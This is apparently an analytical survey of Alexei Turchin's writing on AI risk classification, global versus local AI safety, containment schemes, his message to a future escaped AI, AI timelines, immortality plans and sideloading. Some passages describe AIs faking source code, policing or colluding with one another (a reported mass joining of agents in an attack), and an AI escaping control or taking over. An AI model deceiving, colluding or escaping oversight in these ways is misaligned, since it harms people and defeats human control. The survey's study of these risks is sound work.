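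Turchin and Denkenberger also argue that two benevolent AIs might fight. One might care only about humans and the other about all living things. People could live comfortably under either, but not through a war between them. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had suggested that such AIs could show each other their source code and agree on a common goal, but Turchin and Denkenberger answer that an AI could fake its code. This danger would remain even after people had learned to align each AI separately, and it resembles the arms race case. A mature AI halting would be another catastrophe not caused by bad goals, but they consider it improbable.

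A benevolent AI that controlled all the others might still deal with most of these dangers, and whether to build one is part of the question of how to make every AI safe. Yampolskiy thought this might work but would very likely fail, because the AIs might appear in the wrong order or the benevolent one might be too weak.

The conclusion that no single solution is enough seems right, because the scenarios have different causes. But four causes account for nearly everything in the table (people who intend harm, technical faults, wrong goals and dangerous interactions between systems), so a government would need perhaps four kinds of policy rather than several dozen.

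### Later use of the two schemes

Slattery and colleagues based the causal scheme in their risk repository on Yampolskiy's. They needed an existing scheme to start from and chose his because it was simple, comprehensive, clearly defined and often cited. His paper was then the fifth most cited of those they had found. By November 2025 it was seventeenth, with 138 citations. The current version of the repository, from March 2026, contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

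They then changed it a good deal as they tried it out:

1. They split Yampolskiy's "cause" into two questions: whether the risk came from inside or outside the AI, and whether anyone intended it.
2. When they sorted a sample of risks, "cause" proved too broad, since intention and timing also seemed to be causes. They replaced it with "actor" and moved "environment" there, because they had only ever used it for risks with no actor.
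3. They reduced each question to two main answers plus "other", and "environment" disappeared as a separate category.
4. A reviewer objected that tools are not actors, any more than guns are, so they changed "actor" to "entity".

The finished scheme classifies risks by which entity causes them (a human or an AI), whether the outcome is intentional, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The team defined deployment as use by end users and not just by developers, so the attack on Hugging Face counts as happening before deployment.

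The team's final version improves on Yampolskiy's table by separating an AI that makes a mistake from one that does harm in pursuit of its own goal. Yampolskiy had a single category for an AI that becomes dangerous independently, and the team's first translation of his table treated all such cases as unintentional. The team classed 51 per cent of the risks involving AIs whose goals conflict with human ones as intentional acts by an AI.

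The most common combination in the repository is intentional harm by humans after deployment, with 18 per cent of the risks, followed by unintentional harm by an AI after deployment, with 14 per cent. These figures count what authors write about, not how likely or serious the risks are, so they don't show that Yampolskiy was right to emphasise malice. A quarter of the risks had no clear time and a fifth had no clear entity, so the unclear boundaries between categories that Yampolskiy admitted to remain.

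Competition between developers or states, including arms races, appears in 21 per cent of the documents, but the dangers of several AIs interacting appear in only 7 per cent. Turchin and Denkenberger had given such interactions a separate column in their 2018 classification.

*Astra* (2026) also sorts risks by timing, entity and intent, much as the repository does. It divides timing into development, deployment and use, so a system badly adapted to local conditions falls into a different group from a deepfake made with a working system. The factors match the repository's so closely that they probably came from it, though two groups could have arrived at them independently.

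Turchin is not the lead author of any of the 74 documents in the repository, although his English-language journal paper with Denkenberger proposes a classification of AI risks. The search terms may explain this. Slattery and colleagues searched titles, abstracts and keywords for "framework", "taxonomy" or "review", while Turchin and Denkenberger used "classification". The team also followed citations and asked experts for suggestions, but neither led to the paper's inclusion. The only part of the exchange between Turchin and Yampolskiy that the repository includes is Yampolskiy's table, to which Turchin contributed a map and some comments on a draft.

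## Making one AI safe and making all AI safe

In *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) divided proposals for AI safety into local and global solutions. A local solution makes one AI safe, for example by giving it goals that fit human values or by confining it to an isolated computer. A global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous. A company that uses a local solution to control its own AI does not make a less careful competitor's AI safe. Turchin and his co-authors found far fewer global proposals than local ones.

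They assume that AI above human level is possible this century and will arrive in a world with roughly today's politics. Not everyone accepts this. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers, call the idea that AI could escape human control highly contested.

### Why a safety plan needs a global part

The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. More than one group will be able to build a powerful AI.
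2. Unless something prevents it, at least one group will build a dangerous one.
3. One dangerous AI can cause a global catastrophe even if all the others are safe.
4. A method that makes one AI safe will therefore not prevent a catastrophe unless something extends its effect to the rest.

The best objection to premise 1 is Yudkowsky's scenario of a sudden jump in AI intelligence. If one AI got far ahead of the rest, it could stop anyone else from building another, and making that single AI safe would be enough. But one list of AI businesses already had 957 companies in 2019, and several companies now compete closely at the frontier. The premise seems to hold unless one of them suddenly gets far ahead.

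A critic of premise 2 could say that nobody wants an AI that turns on its owner, so a good safety method would spread by itself. Turchin and colleagues partly agree, and suggest selling safety as a service. But they note that a buyer could use the method to make an AI serve a selfish or dangerous goal.

Premise 3 is the least certain. Safe AIs might contain a dangerous one, as police contain criminals, if they were stronger and had time to react. They might not have time if the dangerous AI could secretly release an engineered virus. Nobody knows whether attack or defence will be easier.

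The conclusion follows if the premises hold, but the global part could be anything that makes one of the premises false, not just a treaty or a world government. Most of the paper's proposals try to do this.

### No AI

Governments could ban self-improving AI or restrict a scarce resource it depends on. For example, the world had about 200 chip factories in 2019, and closing them would stop the supply of new processors. Existing computers might still be enough to build a dangerous AI.

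A ban needs someone to enforce it. The paper considers a United Nations agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. An agency for AI would have to act much faster and be able to use force, possibly including nuclear weapons, so it would amount to a world government for containing AI. According to the paper, countries might agree to this only after a spectacular accident, such as a computer virus that crashed hundreds of aircraft into nuclear power plants. Even then, one secret laboratory could defeat the ban.

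They also discuss destroying the world's electronics with high-altitude nuclear explosions. This could cause mass starvation, and the survivors could eventually build AI again. Milder methods include heavy regulation and making the field look ridiculous, as happened to UFO research. They expect ridicule to backfire, because AI might begin to improve itself anyway and the people working on safety would have lost their credibility.

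The paper rejects all proposals to prevent or delay AI as unethical, because the world would lose the benefits of AI, and as ineffective, because the pressure to build it is too strong. The ethical objection is much weaker against a delay of a few years than against a permanent ban, but the paper groups the two together.

### One AI that prevents the others

If the first powerful AI stopped anyone from building a second, its makers would have to solve the safety problem only once. The AI might gain control by force, by making enough money to buy influence, or by being so good at negotiation that everyone wanted its help. This plan assumes that one team has a long lead. A team that was years ahead could spend some of that time on safety. There is some precedent in the Manhattan Project, whose scientists checked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere.

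Other countries are unlikely to wait and see. If an American AI disabled a Chinese project, that might be an act of war, and China would have a reason to attack before the AI was finished. Merely announcing the plan could provoke a strike. If the AI won and its goals contained a mistake, no rival would be left to correct it.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a gentler version called an AI Nanny. It would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots, and it would keep order while people worked out how to build something better. Turchin and his co-authors suggest building it from a huge store of data and recorded solutions, so that it would be too large to escape over the internet and could not easily redesign itself. Critics replied that making even this AI safe would require solving almost every problem that a superintelligence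 poses.

Building the Nanny also poses a political problem. According to the paper, it may first require a united world government, but a government that powerful could probably enforce a ban without the Nanny.

### A network of AIs that police each other

In this proposal, many AIs of similar power would watch one another and together stop any that started to grow out of control, much as the immune system attacks a cancer cell. Their goals would differ, so a mistake in one AI's goals would not decide everyone's future. To create such a network, AI teams would share their results so that none gained a secret lead. A team that suddenly stopped sharing would arouse suspicion, as German scientists did when they stopped publishing on uranium in 1939.

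The network has to remain stronger than any AI that leaves it, and its members have to settle their disputes peacefully. They also need a reason to protect people. Several AIs could divide up the Earth while staying at peace with each other, and a few members with kind goals might be too weak to stop them.

Building a network is also risky. Bostrom and two colleagues modelled a race to build AI and found that the danger rises with the number of teams, and when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A network needs large numbers and openness, which could make its first members less safe.

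Many AIs may also cooperate against the people in charge. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents had joined in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. These agents all belonged to one company, so they were not the diverse network that Turchin has in mind, but the case is a reason not to assume that AIs will keep one another in check.

### Humans as part of AI

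People might become part of the AI. Someone could copy a human mind into a computer, connect many brains through implants, or build an organisation in which people and software improve each other. The human and the AI would then be one agent, so nobody would have to align one with the other. But a copied mind with bad values would be as dangerous as any other badly aligned AI, and nobody can yet copy a mind.

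Bostrom pointed out a further problem he called the second transition, in which a more powerful AI could develop inside the combined system and no longer need its human parts. Turchin and colleagues conclude that such a system would also need AI police, so this family depends on one of the others.

### Local methods that might spread

The paper recommends choosing local methods that can spread safely. It favours Comprehensive AI Services, the engineer Eric Drexler's proposal for many narrow but superhuman tools with no goals of their own. It also suggests selling cheap, ready-trained "robotic mind-bricks", so that few people would have a reason to build a riskier AI.

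This approach is more realistic than a world government because it relies on ordinary commercial motives. Its weakness, which the writer Gwern Branwen had already identified, is that a tool becomes more useful when it can act by itself, so somebody will turn it into an agent. Companies have since done this with language models. Cheap products also won't stop a buyer who wants a weapon, and the paper again relies on surveillance and AI police to stop such buyers.

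### A message to any future AI

Turchin also prepared for the possibility that all of this fails. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) is addressed mainly to an AI that has escaped control but is not yet superintelligent. He entered an earlier version (Turchin, 2017) for an AI alignment prize, and he posted the English text under a Russian title on Proza.ru, a Russian self-publishing site.

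He expects a self-improving AI to read whatever people have written about AI. He worries that much of it reads like advice to deceive its owners and take over the world, so he offers about 40 reasons to do otherwise, including these:

- **Dependence.** An AI that killed everyone early on would lose its electricity supply.
- **Irreversibility.** An AI that spares people can change its mind later, but one that kills them can't get them back.
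- **Low cost.** Turchin allows 10 tons of material per person for living in space, or about 100 billion tons for everyone. This is less than one part in 100 billion of the solid matter easily available in the inner solar system.
- **A bargain.** People create the AI, and it repays them with kindness.
- **Testing.** The AI may be in a simulation whose owners will switch it off if it harms people.

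The last idea builds on a 2007 proposal by Rolf Nelson. He promised that if people ever built a friendly AI, he would have it simulate hostile ones and switch off any that destroyed humanity. A hostile AI could then never be sure that its world was real. Turchin adds that there may be simulations within simulations, so an AI that broke out of one might still be under observation.

He puts the chance that the AI is in a simulation at 0.5, the chance that the simulation tests its behaviour at 0.1, and the chance that the test concerns violence towards its creators at 0.1. Multiplied together, they give

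0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005

or 0.5 per cent. If kindness costs a millionth of the AI's resources, the benefit is 5,000 times the cost. Turchin calls the probabilities minimum estimates, but they are guesses. His supporting evidence includes the equal apparent sizes of the Sun and Moon, and the fact that the Russian name for Jesus, Иисус, begins with ИИ, the Russian abbreviation for AI.

### Would it persuade an AI with fixed goals?

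The message is meant to persuade an AI such as the paperclip maximiser that sparing people is a better way to achieve its existing goal, so a fixed goal is not an obstacle in itself.

Donald Hobson, who commented on an early draft, found a more serious problem. Suppose an AI cares only about making paperclips in the real world. Nothing it does in a simulation can produce a real paperclip, so it should act as though its world is real. Turchin's best reply is that the AI's makers may test it in a simulation before releasing a copy, which gives an AI that wants real paperclips a reason to pass. But the AI will stop being kind after its release if it no longer suspects a test.

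The calculation also leaves out the danger that people pose to the AI. Let p be the chance that it loses everything for killing people, c the share of its resources that kindness costs, and r the extra chance that it loses everything because people are still alive. Sparing them pays, roughly, if

p > c + r

With Turchin's figures, r has to be below about half a percentage point. An AI whose owners are trying to switch it off could easily face a greater risk. Turchin includes a term for this risk in a general formula but doesn't give it a value.

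He argues that the risk would be small. While an AI depends on human power stations, killing everyone would be suicidal, and once it could survive without people, they could no longer hurt it. He thinks little or no time would pass between these two stages. This is stronger than the simulation argument because it doesn't require the AI to believe anything strange. It fails if an AI could run its own factories for several years and still be vulnerable to attack.

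Among the AIs that would ignore the message, Turchin lists those designed to disregard very unlikely rewards and punishments, and those that wrongly believe they are already benevolent, such as one that covers the universe with smiles. To keep other people from manipulating future AIs with their own messages, Turchin claims, among other things, to be a messenger from the simulation's owners, and declares all later prophets "phony". Anyone could easily manipulate an AI that took such claims seriously, but an AI that didn't would have no reason to trust Turchin's.

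Even if it worked, people might not like the result. The cost estimate is for keeping people in a space station, and Turchin admits that leaving them the whole Earth would be the most expensive option. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a later LessWrong post that drew on his message, met similar objections. One reader feared that such arguments would replace extinction with lives not worth living, and a reply with almost the same title pointed out that they justify keeping far fewer humans than there are now. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* suggests that an AI might keep people somewhat like domesticated animals, in case they proved useful.

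Turchin estimates a chance of about 1 per cent that this message, or a better one, would make an unsafe AI safer. He presents it as a last resort, and its main merit is that it requires almost no resources.

### The earliest date of dangerous AI

The time available to arrange any of this depends on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Assessing the future plausibility of future catastrophically dangerous AI*, a preprint of a paper published in 2019, Turchin argued that forecasters should ask how soon it might arrive, as an engineer asks how soon a bridge might collapse. Most forecasters instead looked for the median date, by which AI is as likely as not to have arrived, but people who prepare for that date will be too late half the time.

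He defined dangerous AI as AI powerful enough to cause a global catastrophe. It might act independently, improve itself or help people make weapons, and it needn't resemble a human mind. In the abstract he put its earliest arrival within the coming 10 to 20 years, and in the conclusion he wrote that it could come within a decade. He used several kinds of evidence:

- **Expert polls.** In a large survey, the chance of human-level AI rose by about 1.25 percentage points a year, reaching 12.5 per cent before 2027. The median date was about 2061.
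- **Hardware.** Turchin took 10 petaflops (10 million billion calculations a second) as a low estimate of the brain's power. About $2 million bought that much in 2018. But the published estimates he cites differ by a factor of about 300 billion, so passing one of them means little.
- **Neural networks.** Errors in recognising images had halved every 1.3 years, and the largest networks had grown about a hundredfold in five years. He expected them to have as many connections as a brain by about 2024.
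- **Historical acceleration.** Several authors had fitted curves to human history that shoot up to infinity. One, from 1960, predicted an infinite human population on 13 November 2026, and Turchin accepts that population stopped following it in the 1960s. He moved the date of another from 2004 to the 2020s, which suggests that the method can survive any failure.
- **Random timing.** AI research was 67 years old in 2018. If that was a random moment in its history, it had an even chance of ending within another 67 years. Turchin cut this to about seven years because the number of researchers had grown tenfold, and called the result speculation.

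Only the trends in hardware and neural networks provide much information about AI itself, and they are closely connected because faster chips make larger networks possible. Turchin acknowledged that the experts in the polls had seen the same trends. Agreement among the methods is therefore weaker support than it appears.

The dates are also inconsistent. Turchin's threshold for concern was a 5 per cent chance, which the poll's figures would give after four years, and most of the earliest dates in his summary table are 2021 or 2022. His abstract allows up to 20 years, after which the same figures would give a 25 per cent chance.

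Turchin (2021), in *Catastrophically Dangerous AI is Possible Before 2030*, explained that the journal's reviewers had advised him to remove specific dates because they might encourage governments to race for AI. He admitted that the dates of 2021 and 2022 had been wrong, and now gave a 10 per cent chance before 2030. He noted that progress in image recognition had stalled since early 2020, but thought GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had shown that powerful general AI was possible.

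### The forecast in 2026

Seven or eight of Turchin's 10 to 20 years have passed, and no AI has caused a global catastrophe. Some have come closer to Turchin's definition, mainly as tools for attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cyberattacks under the company's safety framework. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards, but that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Both are companies' assessments of their own products, and neither shows that the model could cause a global catastrophe.

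Forecasters still disagree widely about when the first general AI will arrive. In July 2026 the median date on Metaculus, a forecasting site, was October 2032. In a survey that spring, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a median of 2050, using a more demanding definition and assuming that such AI arrives before 2100. Turchin's estimate of a 10 per cent chance before 2030 looks cautious beside the Metaculus date and is compatible with a median of 2050. He was right to take early dates seriously when the median expert expected another four decades, though his curves of history contributed nothing to that.

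### Proposals to slow down

In case advanced AI arrived early, Turchin recommended emergency measures such as limiting AIs' abilities, reaching international agreements and concentrating research in a few trusted centres. Some proposals from 2026 are similar. The news agency ANI reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. *Paths and waystations in AI safety* also treats restraint as one of three requirements for safety, along with better safety techniques and accurate evaluation of risk.

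Placing evaluators inside one company is a local measure, while a coordinated slowdown is a global one. Turchin and his co-authors would put the slowdown in the "no AI" family, although its purpose is to gain time for making AI safe. They observed that slowing down requires everyone to take part, whereas one group can speed up alone. NDTV Profit reported that the accord six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It is therefore far weaker than the armed inspectorate that Turchin and his co-authors thought a ban would need.

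A slowdown could work with less than that as long as only a few companies can afford to build the most powerful systems. But if computing power keeps getting cheaper, as Turchin expected, more groups will be able to build them, and an agreement among six companies will cover less and less of the danger.

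## Immortality plans and the place of extinction risk in them

Batin and Turchin told readers of their futurology book that everyone shares responsibility for whether humanity survives. Turchin also gave immortalists a selfish reason to prevent extinction. Turchin (2019), in *Multilevel Strategy for Personal Immortality*, gives the name "immortality warrior" to someone whose main goal is to live indefinitely. Such a person should care about global catastrophes, he writes, because they would end any chance of doing so. In full, the argument runs like this:

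1. Someone who escapes death from ageing could live for centuries.
2. Over centuries, a small yearly risk of a global catastrophe adds up to a large one.
3. A catastrophe that kills everyone will kill the immortalist too.
4. An immortalist therefore has a selfish reason to prevent disasters that other people leave to later generations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the risk of extinction is 0.2 per cent a year. Someone who would otherwise live for 1,000 years loses about 570 of them on average, compared with about five weeks for someone who would otherwise die in ten years.

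The argument therefore has almost no force for a person who expects to die within ten years, unless that person hopes to be revived through cryonics. At the same yearly risk, a frozen patient who waits a century for revival faces an 18 per cent chance that extinction comes first. A dying person who doesn't believe in cryonics can still want to prevent extinction for the sake of grandchildren or strangers, but those reasons have nothing to do with immortality.

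An article in Merion West, an online magazine, makes a similar case. It quotes the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey, who sees a 50 per cent chance that by 2036 medicine will be adding years to people's lives as fast as they live them. If that happens, some people alive today will live into the far future. *Prudential longtermism is defanged*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that people who have less than 100 years left and want to live longer should be concerned with the next 100 years, not the far future. This objection does little to weaken Turchin's case, because he expects the main dangers to come this century.

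A more serious problem is that one person can do very little about extinction. If a donation cut the risk by one in a million, someone hoping to live 1,000 years would gain at most about nine hours of life. Giving up smoking gains about ten years, by the figure Turchin uses. The donation looks better to someone hoping to live a million years, who would gain up to a year.

Turchin answers that immortalists have to cooperate. If they all look after only themselves, nobody develops the treatments they need, and if they all neglect their own health, they die before the treatments arrive. This is a good reason for immortalists to agree to share the work, but a purely selfish immortalist would still prefer the others to do it.

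One person's attempt to live longer can also endanger everyone else. Turchin warns people who experiment on themselves against using self-replicating viruses to deliver genes, because one might spread and cause a global catastrophe.

### Four plans for one person

Turchin's plans for a single person are layered like his plans for humanity. He set them out in a roadmap, which an article on the IEET site called the political programme of the Longevity party. The article's author and Turchin had presented the roadmap near the White House to draw attention to life extension.

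Plan A is to stay alive until advanced AI exists. Boing Boing's *Scientist proposes new plan to resurrect the dead with a Dyson sphere* (2021) quotes Turchin's description of it as a relay race, in which older people move from one treatment to the next as each becomes available. He tells young optimists that they can either do nothing "or just fund MIRI", the institute where Yudkowsky worked on AI safety.

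Turchin expects the simplest early treatments, such as diets and the diabetes drug metformin, to add less than ten years of life even in combination. A complete cure for cancer would add only about three years to the average life, because the risk of death rises so steeply in old age. Later treatments would stop ageing, rejuvenate the body and eventually replace it.

Even people who did not age would die in accidents. Turchin takes the yearly death rate of ten-year-old white girls in the United States, 0.0084 per cent, and calculates a life expectancy of 5,925 years. A constant risk of that size actually gives about 11,900 years, but either figure falls short of immortality. He therefore ends Plan A with mind uploading, the transfer of a mind to a computer, where it can have backup copies.

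Until that last step, Plan A only has to keep one living brain working, so there is no question about whether the same person survives. The main objection is that it will probably come too late. Turchin gives radical life extension a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2100 if no catastrophe happens, but he expects most people now alive to have died by then. Proving that a treatment extends human life can take decades.

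Plan B, cryonics, has to preserve the brain's structure well enough for a future technology to recover the person's memories and character. Turchin also mentions preserving the brain with chemicals or in thin slices on glass, as Soviet scientists did with Lenin's. Nobody knows whether any of these methods preserves enough of the structure. As evidence for cryonics, Turchin cites an experiment in which a worm kept a learned memory after storage in liquid nitrogen, but that species has 302 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain.

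A cryonics company also has to survive until its patients can be revived. In 2019 there were only about 250 patients, in three facilities, and Turchin feared that without new customers the companies would fail before then. He puts the chance of success at around 10 per cent.

Plan C, digital immortality, preserves only information about a person, which a future AI would use to build a model of him. Turchin recommends recording facts that are unique to the person, related to his preferences and useful for predicting his behavior. A bank card's PIN doesn't qualify because it reveals nothing about its owner's character. The plan suits people who are old and poor, since they can start with pen and paper.

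The main objection is that the model might be a different person with the same memories. If an AI built the model while the original person was still alive, that person would hardly think his own death had stopped mattering. Turchin admits that he can't solve this problem and recommends saving as much information as possible in case someone else does. That is sensible because it costs so little, but it doesn't show that the original person would survive.

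A future AI might also prefer to create new, happier people instead of reviving the dead. Turchin replies that the same reasoning would justify killing old people and spending their pensions on raising children. This is a good reply to anyone who cares only about total happiness, but a person can reject killing the old and still feel no duty to revive the dead.

Plan D depends on good luck. Its main version, quantum immortality, relies on an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which the world constantly branches. Nobody has to preserve anything, because the next moment of a person's experience already exists in some branch. Turchin grants the severe objections that the branches may not exist, that a distant copy may not be the same person, and that the share of branches containing the person keeps shrinking. The person might also survive only as someone extremely old and sick, in constant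 pain.

Turchin thinks cryonics would improve this prospect, because a person would be successfully revived in far more branches than he would stay barely alive in for centuries. That may be true of the branches in which he survives, but it doesn't make cryonics any more likely to work. Turchin estimates that the patient would never wake up in about 90 per cent of branches.

### One point of failure

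Turchin writes that all the survival plans depend on a friendly AI in the end. It would repair frozen brains, build models from old diaries and run the computers that hold uploaded minds. If AI turns out badly, Plans A, B and C all fail.

In an invented example, if AI turns out well, Plan A has a 30 per cent chance of working, and Plan B has a 10 per cent chance if Plan A fails. Together they give a 37 per cent chance of survival. If AI has only a 50 per cent chance of turning out well, the chance of survival falls to 18.5 per cent, and even perfect cryonics could not raise it above 50. On these numbers, safer AI would help an immortalist far more than a better diet, which supports Turchin's advice to the young about MIRI.

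In his paper on personal immortality, Turchin leaves global catastrophes out of his plans and assumes that people are making every necessary effort to prevent them.

Turchin made a similar simplification in his draft *Fighting aging as an effective altruism cause* (2018), which argues that effective altruists should fund research on ageing. He assumes that radical life extension arrives in 2100 and that metformin adds three years to the average life in the meantime. An extra 250 million people would then live long enough to benefit. Trials to prove that metformin works would cost $60 million, or 24 cents per life saved, which he calls 10,000 times cheaper than saving a life with malaria nets.

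Turchin's map of risks puts the total chance of extinction by 2050 at 50%, which would raise the price only to 48 cents. A bigger problem is that his price covers trials of metformin but not supplying it, and the drug may not extend life at all. He adds that fighting ageing should not replace work against extinction, because the two causes complement each other.

### What AI was expected to do about ageing

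In *Artificial Intelligence in Life Extension*, Batin, Turchin and colleagues (2017) described what AI at three levels of ability could do for life extension. They wanted to find uses for each level because superintelligence might not arrive in time for people now alive.

At the first level, narrow AI would look for combinations of drugs that slow ageing. Single drugs extend the lives of mice by 10 to 15 per cent, and the authors expected perhaps 5 per cent in people. Combinations might do better, but testing every combination of 10 drugs takes 1,024 experiments, and 20 drugs take more than a million, even with only one dose of each. A neural network could pick out the promising combinations, much as Google DeepMind's AlphaGo does with moves in the board game Go.

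Narrow AI would also search medical records and data from wearable devices for biomarkers, measurements that show how fast a person is ageing. With good biomarkers, researchers could find out whether a drug works without waiting for everyone in the trial to die, which would remove the main delay in Plan A. Good biomarkers are hard to find because many signs of ageing, such as grey hair, have little to do with what kills people.

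At the second level, AI with roughly human ability would give everyone a personal robot doctor. The AI would run experiments with little human help, and people would connect it to their bodies and brains through implants. At the third, a superintelligence would design tiny robots to replace living cells, upload minds, scan frozen brains and reconstruct the dead from whatever records they had left.

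Batin and colleagues leave AI safety in general outside the paper's scope, but they consider whether medical AI would be especially safe. They argue that a superintelligence that grew out of medical AI might keep better values than one that grew out of military AI, because medical AI exists to keep people alive and military AI to kill them. They also hope that people linked by brain implants would form a network that could stop dangerous AIs.

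They then give two reasons for the opposite view. Medical research could lead to AI modelled on the brain, which Bostrom considers dangerous. People might also control medical AI less strictly than military AI, so it could begin rapid, uncontrolled self-improvement.

The paper's abstract says that medical superintelligence "could be safer" than military AI. The version of the abstract on the journal's website, credited to Batin and Turchin, says "intrinsically safer", but the paper does not show this. The argument depends on an AI keeping its makers' values as it becomes more capable, and whether it would is a central question in AI safety. A medical purpose doesn't prevent misuse either, because software made to design drugs can also generate molecules for chemical weapons.

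### Copying a person with a language model

Turchin has since tried to carry out part of Plan C with existing AI. Turchin and Sitelew (2024), in *Sideloading*, describe how to make a model of a living person by giving a large language model a very long description of him. They call the result a "sideload", a term from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. The method has four parts:

1. The person lists at least 100 facts about himself, and preferably 500, starting with those that best predict his behaviour.
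2. He adds diaries as a long-term memory and chat logs as examples of his style.
3. About 30 general rules instruct the language model to play the person and to write out his thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as his answers.
4. He questions the sideload, corrects its mistakes by adding facts or rules, and tries again.

Turchin made several dozen AI versions of himself in 2024, mainly with models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. His file of facts was about 500 pages long, and his memory file contained 15 years of diaries. He asked each version about his schools, friends and research, and also asked for an interesting tweet. He judged whether the answers sounded like him and showed samples to two friends.

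After about a month's work, he estimated that the sideload got 70 per cent of facts right and matched his personality 20 per cent of the time. It produced almost no original ideas, and most of the tweets were banal.

He made these estimates himself, without a controlled test, and admits he knew which questions to expect and had already written down the answers. For comparison, Turchin and Sitelew cite an experiment in which other researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts could tell its answers from Dennett's more often than chance, but ordinary readers could not.

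The sideload was ruder than Turchin is, which he blames on stereotypes about his age and nationality. When asked hard questions, it went back to answering like an ordinary AI assistant. *The Limitations of Finetuning* (2024), a blog post credited to AI-Turchin, fits the low score for personality. It reads like marketing copy and refers to Turchin in the third person as "renowned".

Turchin and Sitelew nevertheless call sideloading "the only technology for immortality that actually works as of 2024". They also say that only cloning, among immortality methods, would be less likely to produce the same person, and that sideloads presumably have no conscious experience. On those terms, a sideload is a record that can answer questions, not a way of staying alive. The other uses they suggest are more convincing. A sideload might help someone with failing memory, look after a frozen patient's projects,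 or help doctors check the patient's memories if they ever revive him.

They take the ethics of sideloading more seriously than they would need to if a sideload were only a record. They argue that people who call a sideload almost a copy when it pleases them can't dismiss it as just a program when it seems to suffer. They therefore recommend that people experiment on themselves first, get consent before modelling anyone else, and keep every conversation so that a later version can remember it.

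Sideloads can also disappear. Sitelew listed 25 attempts to model a person, and the data for all six open-source ones was still available in September 2024. Of the 19 closed ones, only four could be confirmed to be online and open to the public, and 12 were lost or likely to be lost when their creators died. Turchin has put his files online for anyone to use and expects them to last as long as the internet does.

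## Whether the deaths from ageing justify hurrying AI

Turchin's plans for personal survival all ultimately depend on advanced AI, so anyone who follows them has a reason to want it soon. That person also has a reason to want it to be safe, but making it safe may take longer than they have left to live.

### The case for speed and the case for caution

The immortalist argument for speed runs like this:

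1. Ageing kills about 40 million people a year.
2. An advanced AI with good goals could end ageing.
3. Each year without such an AI therefore costs about 40 million lives.
4. So people should build it as fast as they can.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) puts deaths from all causes at about 170,000 a day, or 62 million a year. Proponents of hurrying AI attribute roughly two-thirds of these deaths to ageing. An author in Merion West credits the toilet with saving over a billion lives and argues that, since holding it back would have been wrong, holding back AI that could extend life is wrong too. But a badly designed AI might kill everyone, a risk that toilets never posed.

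The argument for caution starts from that worry:

1. An advanced AI with the wrong goals could kill all 8.2 billion people, immortalists included.
2. Developers in a hurry are more likely to build one.
3. People can end a delay that has gone on too long, but nobody can undo an extinction.
4. So developers should wait for as long as waiting makes AI sufficiently safer.

The third premise gives some support to both sides, because the people who die during a delay can't come back either. A person can accept all the premises on both lists and still not know whether to hurry, because that depends on how much safer a year's delay would make AI.

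### Where the Russian immortalists stood

Turchin took both arguments seriously. He told proto.life in 2021 that AI probably could destroy humanity. He included creating AI soon in his chart of ways to prevent extinction, but labelled it "bad plan?". In Plan A of his strategy for personal immortality, he asks the patient to survive until advanced AI exists, but doesn't ask anyone to build it sooner.

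He did not favour a general delay, however. In 2019 he and his co-authors rejected every proposal to prevent or delay AI, though at about the same time he recommended emergency limits in case dangerous AI came early. The two views are compatible if he opposes delaying AI in general but accepts limits in an emergency. In 2026 he was still warning about rogue AI, and there is no sign that he had come to support either a race or a long pause.

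Batin's position is known mostly from what he wrote with Turchin. Batin and colleagues hoped that narrow AI would help people now alive survive until more advanced AI appears. Batin and Turchin saw no contradiction between investing in life extension and building an aligned AI, since life extension would keep more people alive to benefit from that AI. This reasoning works for people whom medicine can keep alive long enough, but the conflict between speed and safety remains for someone who will probably die within five years.

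It isn't clear whether Medvedev or Pride thought the deaths from ageing justified hurrying AI. Both helped to run a cryonics company, and people who expect to be frozen have less reason to hurry, but that is only a guess about their interests and doesn't show what they thought.

### The break-even sum

Suppose that a year's delay costs 40 million lives and that a failed AI would kill all 8.2 billion people. The delay breaks even for people now alive if it lowers the chance of extinction by

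40 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.5 per cent

or half a percentage point. If waiting a year would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9 per cent, the delay saves about 82 million lives on average and costs 40 million. If it would reduce the risk only to 9.9 per cent, it saves 8 million and costs 40 million.

Counting lives equally makes sense if a successful AI would give everybody the same long future, whatever their age. The sum changes if other assumptions do:

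- **All deaths.** If AI would prevent nearly every death and not just those from ageing, a year's delay costs 62 million lives, and the break-even point rises to about 0.76 percentage points.
- **Failure.** The people who die during a delay would have lived on only if the AI had worked. If it has a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone, half of those 40 million would have died anyway, and the break-even point falls to about a quarter of a point. The more dangerous AI is, the less a delay has to achieve.
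- **A smaller benefit.** If AI added only ten years to each life, a year's delay would cost 400 million years of life. Extinction would cost about 328 billion, at 40 years per person. The break-even point is then about 0.12 points.

The sum can also be used to test an actual proposal. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. If it would otherwise arrive in 2030, about 400 million more people would die from ageing. To be worthwhile for people alive today, the delay would have to lower the risk by about five percentage points, or somewhat less after allowing for the chance of failure. Somebody who puts the risk at 30 per cent might well accept this trade, but somebody who puts it at 1 per cent could not, because even eliminating the risk would lower it by only one point.

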